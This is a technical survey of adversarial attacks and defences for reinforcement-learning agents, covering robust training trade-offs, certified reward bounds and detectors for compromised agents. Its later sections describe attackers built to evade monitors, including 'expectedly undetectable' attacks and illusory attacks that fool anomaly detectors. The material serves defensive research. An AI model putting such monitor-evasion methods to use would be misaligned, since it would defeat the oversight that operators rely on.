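Suppose a walking robot can reach its goal along a narrow ledge or by a longer path. On the ledge, it earns a reward of 10 if its tilt readings are accurate and 2 if an attacker forges them. On the longer path, it earns 7 either way, because the path is wide enough that forged readings do no harm. A robot trained for the worst case takes the longer path, since 7 is more than 2, and so earns 3 less than it could have on every trip without an attack.

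Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. If an attacker forges the readings on a share $p$ of trips, the robot earns $10-8p$ on average by taking the ledge, which exceeds the longer path's 7 when $p$ is below 37.5%. It averages 9.92 on the ledge if 1% of trips are attacked, and 6 if half are. The strict max-min objective does not include $p$, because it treats the attack as certain. A designer who mixes attacked and normal episodes in training is in effect choosing a value for $p$. The robot learns to take the ledge if a quarter of its training episodes are attacked, and the longer path if half are.

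### Measured costs

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared several regularized agents, including CAR-PPO, which the paper introduced. The table gives each agent's average reward without an attack, then its lowest average reward under any of six attacks, including the single-network attacker and PA-AD.

| Training | Hopper | Two-legged walker | Half-cheetah | Four-legged "ant" |
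|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,081 → 79 | 4,622 → 336 | 5,048 → −213 | 5,381 → −3,107 |
| Zhang and colleagues' penalty | 3,518 → 1,286 | 4,875 → 997 | 4,780 → 1,443 | 5,367 → 2,355 |
| RADIAL | 3,254 → 993 | 2,531 → 426 | 4,739 → 1,327 | 4,358 → 2,364 |
| WocaR | 3,629 → 1,171 | 4,226 → 1,064 | 4,723 → 2,270 | 4,069 → 1,830 |
| CAR-PPO, gradient search | 3,711 → 1,652 | 4,755 → 4,303 | 5,053 → 4,860 | 5,029 → 3,099 |

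The effect of robust training on nominal performance varies widely in these results. Every hardened hopper earned more than the ordinary one even without an attack, but RADIAL reduced the walker's nominal performance by 45% and WocaR reduced the ant's by 24%. Zhang and colleagues' original penalty never reduced nominal performance by more than about 5%. In other studies, the half-cheetah that Nakanishi and colleagues trained with VALT-EPS lost 45% of its nominal reward, while the success rate of Ahmed's hardened path-finding robots fell by less than one percentage point.

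Some of the apparent gains from robust training may come from longer training. For the Atari games, Li and colleagues took an ordinary agent that had trained for 6 million steps and trained it for robustness for another 4.5 million. In Road Runner, the ordinary agent scored about 41,500 and the robust one about 49,400. If the ordinary agent had only the first 6 million steps, part of the difference is due to the additional training rather than to robustness.

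Those 4.5 million steps on one graphics card took 27 hours with Zhang and colleagues' penalty, 20 with WocaR, 14 with CAR-DQN (the Atari version of CAR-PPO) and 12 with RADIAL. The paper gives no time for ordinary training, so these figures don't show how much time each defence adds.

Training against a learned adversary usually takes longer. In *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) say that the half-cheetah agent needs 2 million frames when it trains against PA-AD, and less than 40% of that with WocaR. But Li and colleagues trained WocaR on the same robot for 2 million steps, so the saving depends on when researchers stop training.

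### Is the loss avoidable?

Li and colleagues argue that robustness and nominal performance need not conflict, and that earlier methods lost reward because their training objectives pulled the agent away from the best actions. They assume that the attacker can show the agent a false state only if the best action there is also the best action in the true state. The best action in state $s$ is the action $a$ with the highest $Q^*(s,a)$, the return from taking $a$ in $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, with no attacks. Under this assumption, the ordinary optimal policy still takes the best action when attacked, so it loses no reward, and no policy can earn more.

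The result therefore depends on how often the assumption holds. Li and colleagues prove that it can fail only within $\varepsilon$ of a state where two actions tie for best, or where $Q^*$ is discontinuous and the best action changes. They argue that such states are very rare in complex tasks, because their volume shrinks roughly as $\varepsilon^d$, where $d$ is the number of readings.

That rate is right for isolated points, but ties usually form boundaries. Where $Q^*$ is continuous, the best action can't change from "left" to "right" without passing through a tie, so a surface of ties separates the two regions. The layer within $\varepsilon$ of a surface shrinks only in proportion to $\varepsilon$. Suppose there are 48 readings, each distributed uniformly and independently between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon=0.05$. If the best action depends on whether one reading is above 0.5, the assumption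 fails in 10% of states. If it depends on whether the average of all 48 is above 0.5, the assumption fails in about 77%, because the average is usually within 0.05 of the boundary and the attacker can shift it by that much. Real robots don't visit states uniformly, so these percentages are only illustrations, but they are far larger than $\varepsilon^{48}$.

The assumption is more convincing for images. Li and colleagues report that in Atari games the true and altered frames usually have the same best action, which makes sense when no pixel changes by more than 1/255 and the ball stays where it was. The assumption is least convincing where the trade-off matters most. On the ledge, for example, a robot tilting slightly left and one tilting slightly right need opposite corrections, so a small forgery changes which action is best. If the assumption held there, the robot would earn 10 on the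 ledge even under attack and would have no reason to avoid it. The adversary in Zhang and colleagues' three-state example violates the assumption in every state.

The theory also covers only finite sets of actions. A robot's best joint targets change a little with almost any change in its readings, so hardly any forged reading meets the condition exactly. Forged readings that nearly meet it may reduce performance only slightly, but the theorem doesn't bound the loss.

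Ordinary training doesn't find the robust policy even where one exists, because it reduces the average error, which can be small even when the agent is wrong in some narrow ranges of states. For example, if states lie on a line from 0 to 1, the agent might choose wrongly in ten evenly spaced intervals, each 0.0001 wide. It is then wrong in only 0.1% of states, but an attacker with $\varepsilon=0.05$ can reach one of those intervals from every state. Li and colleagues therefore aim to reduce the largest error. To compute their loss, they search for the worst perturbation of each observation in a batch and give more weight to the observations with the largest errors.

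Their own tests suggest that the search matters more than the weighting. When they weighted all observations equally, the Road Runner agent still scored about 36,800 under attack, compared with 48,200 for the standard version and zero for agents trained on ordinary average errors.

CAR-PPO also needs careful tuning of the setting that controls how strongly the loss is weighted towards the largest errors. On the walker, making this setting ten times smaller cut the nominal reward from 4,755 to 3,247 and the reward under the worst attack from 4,303 to 1,098. Making it ten times larger cut them to 3,400 and 1,362. The results show that a hardened agent can match an ordinary one at small attack budgets on these tasks, and that better training can recover much of what earlier methods lost, but not that the trade-off disappears when an attacker can make two situations with different best actions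 look alike.

### Weighing the two aims with beliefs

Belaire and colleagues accept a trade-off and try to make the agent only as cautious as the evidence justifies. Their objective uses the agent's belief $b$, which assigns a probability to each true state that could have produced the observation $s_o$. The adversarial counterfactual error is $V(s_o)-U(b)$, where $V$ is the policy's value if the observation is true and $U$ is its value given the belief and the attacker's interference.

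This is hard to compute, so they train on a substitute that adds up the error in the reward at each step:

$$C(s_o,b)=R(s_o,a)-R(b,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[C(s_o',b')\big]$$

Here $R(b,a)$ is the reward averaged over the belief, and $s_o'$ and $b'$ are the next observation and belief. Suppose the robot's reading puts it 20 cm from the edge of the ledge, but the true distance could be 5 cm. Walking on gives a reward of 1 at 20 cm and −9 at 5 cm. If the belief assigns a 30% chance to 5 cm, the average reward is −2 and the error is 3. If it assigns a 1% chance, the average is 0.9 and the error is only 0.1, so the robot can walk on. The regret measure in RAD-PPO uses the worst state within reach, so it would be 10 in both cases.

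The agent then maximises its ordinary return minus $\lambda$ times the error. If the substitute were exact, this would be

$$V-\lambda(V-U)=(1-\lambda)V+\lambda U$$

so $\lambda$ acts like an assumed probability of attack. In the choice between the ledge and the longer path, the robot would switch at $\lambda=0.375$, the same point as before. The designer still has to decide how much nominal performance to give up.

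Belaire and colleagues prove that the substitute differs from the true error by at most $\gamma K\Xi/(1-\gamma)$. $K$ is the highest value of any state, and $\Xi$ bounds the total variation distance by which an attack can shift the distribution of the next observation. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, $K$ can be 100, so a $\Xi$ of 1% allows a discrepancy of 99. The theorem helps justify the method but guarantees little about a particular agent. In their experiments on robots, Atari games and motorway driving, the method did better overall than leading defences, including in tests against PA-AD.

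An agent could instead adapt after deployment. Protected, a rival method, prepares a set of policies and chooses among them by playing about 800 complete episodes against the attacker. Belaire and colleagues object that a self-driving car can't wait until after a crash to adapt.

### From a measured score to a certificate

Two of Li and colleagues' Pong agents won every point under both attacks with a budget of 1/255. One was trained with convex relaxation, and bounds on its network proved that no permitted perturbation could change its action in 98.6% of frames. The other was trained with gradient search, and the same calculation could not prove this for any frame. The second agent may be just as safe, but its perfect score shows only that those two attacks failed.

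Proofs about single actions are hard to combine into a proof about the return. In a game of 1,000 frames, a certification rate of 98.6% leaves 14 frames where the attacker might change the action, and one of them could decide the game. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) therefore certifies the total reward directly and allows some actions to change, since some hardly matter, such as a Pong agent's moves while the ball is travelling away from its paddle.

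Their method adds fresh Gaussian noise, with standard deviation $\sigma$, to every observation before the policy acts on it. This is a version of randomized smoothing, a technique from image classification. Adding noise to an image and to a slightly altered copy produces two distributions of possible inputs, with the same shape and slightly different centres. Because the distributions overlap, a label that is very likely under one must be fairly likely under the other.

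This argument fails if the attacker adapts during an episode. The agent's first action reveals something about the noise the agent added, and the attacker sees that action before choosing the next perturbation. The attacker might alter the second observation only when the first action was poor. The attacked episodes then no longer form a shifted copy of the normal cloud, because only part of the cloud has moved.

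Kumar and colleagues repair the argument in two steps. They show that an attacker gains nothing by acting at random. They then prove that, over all possible tasks and policies, the worst case is an attacker who spends the whole budget on one number in the first observation. Roughly, each step's noise is new, so knowing the old noise doesn't help the attacker get past it. The attacker's budget $B$ covers the whole episode, as the square root of the sum of all squared changes. If the smoothed agent reaches a given return with probability at least $p$ when nobody attacks, then under any attack within the budget it reaches that return with probability at least

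$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-B/\sigma\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. An agent that wins 90% of its games is certain to win at least 78% if $B$ is half of $\sigma$, 61% if they are equal and 24% if $B$ is twice $\sigma$.

Applying the formula at each level of return gives a bound on the average. Suppose an agent earns 100 in 80% of episodes, 50 in 19% and nothing in 1%, for an average of 89.5. With $B=\sigma$, it still earns at least 50 in at least 91% of episodes and 100 in at least 44%, so the average is at least 67. The operator estimates the original probabilities from test episodes, so the certificate holds with a stated confidence (Kumar and colleagues used 10,000 episodes and 95% confidence).

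In single rounds of Pong and in balancing a pole on a cart, the certified minimum score for smoothed agents was higher than the score undefended agents got under attack. Smoothed agents scored well above their certified minimum under a real attack, but Kumar and colleagues couldn't tell whether the bound was loose or the attack weak. They constructed a case that reaches the bound exactly, so it can't be improved without assumptions about the task. The bound became uninformative for full games of Pong, probably because the theorem has to cover tasks where one early mistake ruins everything that follows.

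### Certifying actions and returns

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, certify single actions as well as returns, for agents that rate each action with a Q-network. To certify an action, the program averages the network's estimates over many noisy copies of the observation. After rescaling the estimates to run from 0 to 1, let $q_1$ be the average for the best action and $q_2$ for the second best. The best action stays the same for every perturbation smaller than

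$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)\big)$$

With $\sigma=0.1$, $q_1=0.8$ and $q_2=0.6$, the radius is about 0.029. This limits the $\ell_2$ norm of the change to the whole observation, so if the attacker spreads the change evenly over a frame of 84 by 84 pixels, each pixel can change by only 0.00035, less than a tenth of 1/255. More noise makes the averages smoother but also brings them closer together, so beyond some point it shrinks the radius.

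Wu and colleagues bound the return by searching through all the episodes an attacker could cause. At each step, the radii determine which actions an attacker with a given budget could bring about. The program follows each of these actions to build a tree of possible episodes, and the lowest return in the tree is the bound. It holds against adaptive attackers because the tree contains every sequence of actions they could produce. But the method requires a deterministic environment, and the tree grows fast. Two possible actions at each of 20 steps give about a million episodes, although the program can prune many of them.

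A faster method treats all the noise in an episode as one long input. If the attacker can change each of $H$ observations by up to $\varepsilon$, the total budget is $\varepsilon\sqrt H$, and the bound has the same form as Kumar and colleagues' formula. The long-input argument alone seems to cover only perturbations fixed in advance, but Kumar and colleagues' proof extends the formula to attackers who adapt.

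Changing every pixel of a frame by 1/255 amounts to a combined change of 0.33, and doing so for 100 frames takes a total budget $B$ of 3.3. Wu and colleagues found that a $\sigma$ between 0.01 and 0.03 suited most Pong agents, which makes $B/\sigma$ at least 110. At that ratio the formula guarantees nothing, even though bounds on the network can certify single actions against the same change per pixel.

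They tested nine training methods. RADIAL gave the strongest certificates in Freeway, and Zhang and colleagues' penalty with convex relaxation gave the strongest in Pong. In Freeway, agents trained on noise or attacked experience had weaker certificates, and increasing $\sigma$ barely helped them. Some agents that scored the same under attack had very different certificates.

### Certificates for operators who avoid risk

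An average can hide occasional disasters. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* instead bounds a measure that penalises variable returns:

$$\frac1\beta\log\mathbb E\big[e^{\beta G}\big],\qquad \beta<0$$

For small $\beta$ this is close to the mean return plus $\beta/2$ times the variance. A policy that earns 0 or 22 with equal chance averages 11, but with $\beta=-0.1$ it is worth only 5.9, less than a policy that always earns 10.

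The method bounds how far an attack can change the distribution of whole episodes, then finds the worst distribution within that bound. The researchers derive the bound by assuming that the attacker alters only the first observation. Kumar and colleagues proved that, under Gaussian noise, an attack does the most harm when it uses its whole budget at the start, which suggests that the bound also holds for attacks spread over an episode.

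The researchers trained policies with different degrees of risk aversion for a lunar lander, a pole on a cart and a machine that wears out. Moderate risk aversion generally raised the certified bound, even when they judged the policy by its average return, but too much lowered it. In the lander task, the bound improved as the training value of $\beta$ went from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. In the machine task, a repair costs 2 and a breakdown costs 5, so a cautious agent repairs early, and a misread state is then less likely to change its decision. An overcautious agent loses reward on unnecessary repairs.

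Risk-averse training helped most at large budgets, where the certificates are weakest. With the lander's noise of 0.05, a budget of 0.3 allows a total variation distance of 99.7% between attacked and normal episodes, so the attacked episodes could follow nearly any distribution. At such budgets, the bound may mostly reflect how bad a policy's worst episodes are, and risk-averse training improves those episodes.

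### What a certificate leaves out

A robustness certificate covers only perturbations within the budget it was computed for. In Li and colleagues' tests, the Pong agent trained with Zhang and colleagues' penalty and convex relaxation was certified on every frame against perturbations of up to 1/255, but a ten-step gradient attack at 5/255 reduced its score to −19.6, close to the worst possible.

The budget also counts only changes to observations, not shoves or replaced motor commands. Because the operator estimates $p$ from test episodes, the bound applies only if conditions after deployment match those in the tests.

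Nor does a certificate give any notice of an attack. An agent certified to win 78% of its games instead of its usual 90% could lose the difference indefinitely without raising an alarm. Kumar and colleagues' theorem even limits what a monitor could detect, because it applies to any event in an episode, including an alarm. If a monitor raises false alarms in a share $f$ of normal episodes, it can detect at most

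$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(f)+B/\sigma\big)$$

of the attacked ones. With $f=1\%$ and $B$ equal to half of $\sigma$, that is 3.4%. The limit applies even to a monitor that sees the true states, the agent's actions and the noisy observations on which it acts. A monitor that checks the sensor readings before the agent adds its noise can do better.

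## Detection against an informed attacker, and the two defences combined

Hardened policies usually resisted the attackers they had trained with and did worse against new ones. A fair test of a detector should be equally demanding, so the attacker should know how the detector works and train against it.

### An attacker who avoids suspicion

Kazari and colleagues built an attacker of this kind in 2023 to test their detector. It controls the victim's actions and has access to the probability each teammate assigns to each of those actions, as well as the alarm threshold. They call an attack "expectedly undetectable" if the average score that each teammate gives the victim is expected to stay above the threshold at every step. The attacker searches within this limit for the attack that lowers the team's reward most.

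This problem is too hard to solve directly, so the researchers replace the limit with a looser one on the discounted sum of the scores over the episode. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then handle it, with the attacker's reward at each step set to

$$-R_t+\sum_{i}\lambda_i z_{i,t}$$

Here $R_t$ is the team's reward and $z_{i,t}$ is teammate $i$'s score for the victim's latest action. The score is zero for the most expected action and negative for any other. The weight $\lambda_i$ sets how much the attacker tries to avoid that teammate's suspicion. The attacker only tries to do damage when all the weights are zero, and it makes the victim behave almost normally when they are high.

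Any attack that meets the original limit also meets the looser one, so the worst attack under the looser limit does at least as much damage as any expectedly undetectable attack. A defender who could find that worst attack exactly would have an upper bound on the damage from expectedly undetectable attacks. Reinforcement learning only approximates the worst attack, so a trained attacker shows how much damage is possible, but a more damaging attack may exist.

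In the StarCraft example from earlier, advancing scores 0, retreating scores −1.79, and an average below −0.8 triggers an alarm. An informed attacker can avoid the alarm by making the unit retreat in 44% of steps and advance in the rest, for an average of about −0.79. A normal unit retreats in only 10% of steps. The attacker can also save the retreats for the moments when the team most needs the unit to fight.

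### Damage against detectability

Kazari and colleagues trained several attackers with different weights. In both StarCraft battles and Tag, the attackers that were harder to detect did less damage, because they had to keep the victim close to its normal behaviour.

The exception was Foraging, where one attacker did as much damage as an attacker that ignored the detector, but the team detected it in only about 20% of episodes. The researchers suggest two possible reasons. First, the agents' observations may have too little in common for one agent to predict what another will do. If a monitor considers every action about equally likely, every action scores close to zero. Second, the task may require such precise cooperation that a small change in one agent's behaviour causes a large loss. For example, if two agents have to reach an item at the same moment, a victim that always arrives one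 step late can ruin every attempt without making an unusual move.

In 2025 tests with continuous actions, Kazari and colleagues penalised the attacker whenever a teammate's score moved away from its normal mean in either direction. The table shows each attack's damage as a share of the damage done by an attacker that ignored the detector, with the AUC in brackets. The cautious attacker trained with a low penalty and the very cautious attacker with a higher one.

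| Environment | Cautious attacker | Very cautious attacker | Random actions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Multiwalker | 89% (0.929) | 81% (0.954) | 66% (0.995) |
| Tag | 99% (0.988) | 88% (0.968) | 91% (0.843) |
| World Comm | 90% (0.992) | 69% (0.912) | 66% (0.677) |
| Pistonball | 91% (0.907) | 61% (0.876) | 18% (0.997) |

The detector held up fairly well against informed attackers, none of which brought its AUC below 0.876. But these attackers were clearly not the best possible. In Tag, random actions did more damage than the very cautious attacker and were much harder to detect. In World Comm, they did almost as much damage and were harder to detect by an even wider margin. In Multiwalker, the higher penalty made the attacker both less harmful and easier to detect. The tests therefore probably understate what an informed attacker can achieve.

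A stronger attack could keep its shifts in the score small enough to be hidden by the constant $w$ that the detector subtracts at every step. In Multiwalker, where $w$ is 0.5 and a normal robot's score averages −2, an attacker whose actions all score exactly −2.7 never raises either of the detector's running totals above zero. Such an action lies 2.3 predicted standard deviations from the predicted mean, only slightly further than the typical distance of 2 for a normal action. A normal robot's deviations go in random directions, while the attacker can always choose the most harmful direction, but the detector can't distinguish them because the score measures only distance.

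The attacker must know the monitor's exact prediction, and fooling several monitors at once would be harder. In Multiwalker and Pistonball, however, only adjacent agents monitor each other, so the agent at each end has a single monitor. The attack can do more harm when the monitor's prediction is less precise, because the attacker can then make larger changes to the action undetected.

### Attacks that keep the observations consistent

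A detector that monitors an agent's observations has a more fundamental limit. *Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2022) describes attacks that lower an agent's reward while keeping its observations statistically close to normal. It measures closeness by the KL divergence between the distributions of whole episodes, as the agent experiences them, with and without the attack. The attacker must keep this divergence within a limit $\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is zero, the two distributions are identical and no test on the agent's observations and actions can do better than guessing.

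Their simplest example has one step and two states, A and B, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. The agent sees the state and picks an action. An attacker who always shows the wrong state lowers the expected return from 1 to 0, but the agent then sees A in two thirds of episodes instead of one third, so the attack becomes detectable over time. The illusory attacker always shows B when the state is A, but shows A in only half of the episodes when the state is B, so the agent still sees A in one third of episodes. The agent is misled in two thirds of episodes, and its expected return is 1/6.

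For longer tasks, Franzmeyer and colleagues construct a perfect illusory attack from a simulator. If a pole on a cart starts out leaning slightly left, the attacker shows the agent one leaning slightly right. The simulator then calculates how this imaginary pole would respond to the agent's actions, and the attacker shows the agent the result. The agent balances the imaginary pole while the real one falls over. The attack works because the real pole is equally likely to start leaning either way. The attacker needs an accurate model of the physics and almost complete control over the sensor data.

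They also train attackers that have a limited budget and keep the observations only nearly consistent. Training penalises these attackers when the observation they show differs from the one the physics would produce from the previous false observation. To test both kinds of attack, the researchers give each agent a detector that models the normal dynamics and adds up evidence with CUSUM, set to raise an alarm in about 3% of normal episodes. The table gives the average reward, with the share of episodes that triggered an alarm in brackets. The ordinary attack is the single-network attacker of Zhang and colleagues.

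| Task | No attack | Ordinary attack | Trained illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pendulum | −189 (3.2%) | −1,387 (100%) | −980 (3.6%) | −1,205 (3.0%) |
| Pole on a cart | 500 (3.2%) | 9 (100%) | 11 (3.7%) | 30 (3.1%) |
| Half-cheetah | 2,595 (3.1%) | −1,644 (100%) | −241 (0%) | 6 (2.9%) |
| Hopper | 958 (2.8%) | −762 (95.6%) | −261 (1.6%) | 679 (3.1%) |

The detector caught nearly every ordinary attack, but it raised alarms during illusory attacks no more often than chance. Avoiding detection usually made an attack less damaging. The hopper, for example, kept 71% of its reward under the perfect attack. But on the cart, the trained illusory attack was almost as damaging as the ordinary one, and it still made the half-cheetah run backwards.

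The half-cheetah's 0% is oddly low, since 3.1% of normal episodes triggered an alarm. The attacked observations may have fitted the detector's model too well. A second test for behaviour that is too regular, like the one Kazari and colleagues use for actions, might therefore catch this attack, though it could not catch a perfect imitation of normal behaviour.

Ten people also watched short videos of the pendulum and the cart and judged whether each system was the same as in an introductory video. They marked 81% of ordinary attacks as different, but only 32% of illusory attacks, about the same as for normal videos (34%). The sample was small, the clips were short, and both systems were simple.

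An attack that is only nearly undetectable becomes easier to detect if it continues. A standard inequality limits the gap between the true and false positive rates after $n$ independent episodes to at most $\sqrt{n\kappa/2}$. With $\kappa=0.02$, the limit is 0.1 after one episode and 0.5 after 25, and from 100 episodes onwards it no longer rules out perfect detection. For a perfect illusory attack, the limit is zero for any number of episodes.

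The limit applies only to evidence that the attacker controls. Someone standing next to the cart can see the pole fall. Teammates with their own sensors may notice that a victim is responding to a situation that doesn't exist, so the attack doesn't automatically defeat a team's monitors. Franzmeyer and colleagues conclude that software defences may not be enough. They recommend better detectors, robust policies that incorporate detectors, and protection for sensors and their data channels.

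Hardening alone also gave limited protection at large attack budgets, even against ordinary attacks. In tests, randomized smoothing improved performance under attack by an average of 61% at a budget of 0.05, but by only 15% at a budget of 0.2. Training against a learned adversary improved it by 10% and 8% at the same two budgets.

### When most alarms are false

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Take a detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, and suppose one episode in 1,000 is attacked. In a million episodes:

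| | Episodes | Alarms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attacked | 1,000 | 950 |
| Not attacked | 999,000 | 9,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,940 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms, or about 9%, are real. If one episode in ten were attacked, about 91% of the same detector's alarms would be real. If one in 1,000 were attacked, the operator would have to cut the false positive rate to about 0.1%, without missing more attacks, to make half of the alarms real.

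The 95% detection rate may be optimistic against an informed attacker. If the detector's scores follow normal distributions with equal spread in attacked and unattacked episodes, an AUC of 0.95 means catching only half of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. Catching 95% would require an AUC of about 0.998. On the same assumption, the detector that Kazari and colleagues tested in 2025 would catch about 24% to 86% of the informed attacks in the table above.

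A system that automatically removed an agent after every alarm would therefore remove about ten healthy agents for every compromised one. This can still be worthwhile if the team loses little reward by working without one agent. Suppose a compromised agent left in place reduces an episode's reward by 90%, and the team can remove any agent in time to avoid that loss. Automatic removal then breaks even when working without one agent reduces the reward by about 7.8%. It might be worthwhile for a swarm of a hundred robots, but probably not for a team of three.

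An attacker could also exploit automatic removal. Shefin and colleagues found that the first alarm sometimes pointed to a healthy agent that was reacting to the victim, so an attacker might provoke such reactions to get healthy agents removed. If a single report is enough to remove an agent, a compromised agent could also falsely accuse its teammates. In their tests, Kazari and colleagues counted only alarms from agents other than the victim, but an operator doesn't know in advance which reports to ignore.

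They suggest acting only when more than one agent raises an alarm, although in their own tests a single alarm was enough. If each of four monitors had a 95% true positive rate and a 1% false positive rate, and their mistakes were independent, requiring two alarms would raise the share of alarms that are real to about 63%. In practice, monitors watch the same events, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. The rule also can't protect an agent that only one teammate can observe.

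### What to do after an alarm

Franzmeyer and colleagues counted an attack's damage as zero in every episode that their detector flagged, though they acknowledged that a real system may have no suitable response to a detected attack. Kazari and colleagues measured how soon alarms came but did not test how much reward a team would save by acting on them.

One possible response is to switch policies. Havens, Jiang and Sarkar (2018), in *Online Robust Policy Learning in the Presence of Unknown Adversaries*, studied agents that continue to learn while an attacker occasionally distorts their observations. If the agent has only one policy, experience from the attacks changes how it behaves in normal conditions. Their method keeps separate policies for normal conditions and attacks, and a "master" agent chooses between them.

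The master agent doesn't look for strange observations. It looks at whether events turn out better or worse than the policies predict:

$$A_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

If a policy values the current state at 10, receives a reward of 1 and then reaches a state that it values at 5, $A_t$ is about −4. An attacker who keeps the observations plausible may still cause an unexpected loss of reward. Monitoring $A_t$ could therefore work against an illusory attack, provided that the agent still receives a true reward after deployment and the attacker can't alter it. The master always reacts late because it can respond only after an unexpected reward.

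Havens and colleagues first tested the two policies with an "oracle" that always knew whether an attack was under way. In one test, normal and attacked periods each lasted about 200 steps on average. The return during training, rescaled so that 1 is roughly normal performance, was 0.24 with a single policy and 0.55 with two. In evaluation without an attack, it was 0.47 with a single policy and 0.99 with two. This shows that separate policies kept the attacks from spoiling normal behaviour, but the 0.99 does not measure performance under attack.

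When attacks started and stopped every couple of steps, the benefit during training almost disappeared, with returns of 0.75 and 0.76. A real detector would probably have been too slow to follow such changes. In a separate test on an inverted pendulum, a learned master agent mostly chose different policies for normal and attacked periods, but the attacks were random noise or a constant bias, and the attacker didn't optimize them against the policies or the master.

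### Correcting the observation

Another response is to repair the observation and keep the policy. Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, do this with two recurrent networks:

1. They run the trained policy without attacks and record its observations.
2. A detector network learns to compress and reconstruct normal sequences of observations. It flags a new observation if any reading differs from the reconstruction by more than a threshold.
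3. They compute attacks on the recorded observations, without running them on the robot, and train a second network, the denoiser, to recover the true values.
4. When the detector flags an observation, the policy acts on the denoiser's output instead.

The robot never has to fall during training, and the policy's weights don't change. The method can also include adversarial regularization. Xiong and colleagues treat the denoiser and the policy as one network and penalise large changes in their combined output under attack, but adjust only the denoiser. This makes the defended agent smoother.

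Bukharin and colleagues' bound on harm is proportional to the policy's smoothness constant times the error in what the policy observes, so hardening and denoising could reinforce each other. If hardening halves the constant and the denoiser cuts the largest error to a third, the bound falls to a sixth. Xiong and colleagues similarly prove that the loss is at most proportional to the denoiser's largest error, but their measurements of average error don't establish that maximum.

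They tested the defence on PPO agents and on agents trained with TD3, a successor to DDPG. The attacks included one by a learned attacker and one that planned ahead, neither of which was used to train the denoiser. The table gives the PPO agents' lowest average reward under any of the four attacks. The last column is for agents trained with ATLA, Zhang and colleagues' method of training against a learned adversary.

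| Task | Nominal reward kept | Lowest reward, no defence | Lowest reward, detector and denoiser | Lowest reward, ATLA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hopper | 100% | 217 | 2,615 | 1,761 |
| Two-legged walker | 99% | −38 | 1,393 | 1,430 |
| Half-cheetah | 95% | 274 | 3,765 | 4,617 |
| Four-legged "ant" | 97% | −351 | 1,042 | 3,765 |
| Humanoid | 97% | 396 | 1,695 | 2,719 |

The defence helped greatly in every task and barely changed performance without an attack. Xiong and colleagues report that it beat ATLA's lowest reward in five of ten comparisons, but four of those five involved their TD3 agents, while ATLA uses PPO. Among the PPO agents, the defence did better only on the hopper, so ATLA was usually more robust when both used the same learning algorithm.

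False alarms matter much less here than when an alarm removes an agent, because each one only replaced a true observation with a close estimate. The researchers could therefore tune the threshold to miss almost no attacks, while accepting false alarms on as many as 5% of normal observations, or 50 times in a 1,000-step episode. Every defended agent still kept at least 91% of its nominal reward.

The tests also included attackers that knew about the defence. In the worst case, such an attacker lowered a defended ant's reward by a further 28%. But in 23 of 40 tests, the agent earned more against the informed attacker than against the original one. A competent attacker would never do worse by knowing more, because it could always use the original attack. The tests therefore don't establish how far an informed attacker can reduce the reward.

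The paper's description of these attacks is also inconsistent. The main text describes an attacker who reduces the difference that the detector checks, but the formulas in the appendix reward the attacker for pushing the detector's reconstruction away from the true observation, which would tend to trigger an alarm. If the researchers used those formulas, their attacks were partly self-defeating. A consistent sequence of false observations might work better, because the detector would treat it as normal and never trigger the denoiser.

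### How the two defences divide the work

Hardening can give a detector time to work. Kazari and colleagues' 2025 detector typically needed fewer than five steps to flag a damaging attack, and in most environments their informed attackers delayed it very little. If an ordinary robot falls after three steps of attack, an alarm after five comes too late. A hardened robot that stays upright for 50 steps has time to switch to a second sensor or stop safely.

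The same reasoning applies over many episodes. Let $h$ be the share of an episode's reward that the team loses under attack, and $p$ the chance that the detector catches the attack in any one episode. If, after a detection, the operator ends the attack before the next episode, the expected total loss is about $h/p$ times one episode's reward.

| Team | Loss per attacked episode | Chance of detection | Expected total loss |
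|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 90% | 95% | 0.95 episodes |
| Hardened, attack still visible | 10% | 95% | 0.11 episodes |
| Hardened, attack mostly hidden | 10% | 5% | 2.0 episodes |

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that hardening can increase the total loss if it makes an attack much harder to detect. The earlier ceiling on detection implies that this risk is greater with forged observations than with replaced actions. If the detector never catches an attack, such as a perfect illusory one, the loss continues as long as the attack does, and of the two defences, only hardening reduces it.

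Kazari and colleagues tested their detectors on teams with ordinary training, so their results don't show how well detection works on a hardened team. The beliefs inside BATPAL agents come closest to combining detection with robust training, but Kazari and Dán didn't test them as an alarm. An external detector might also misjudge BATPAL agents, because they change their behaviour when they suspect a teammate. A healthy agent that responds correctly to an attack could look abnormal to predictors trained only on unattacked episodes, so the predictors might also need examples of healthy agents responding to attacks.
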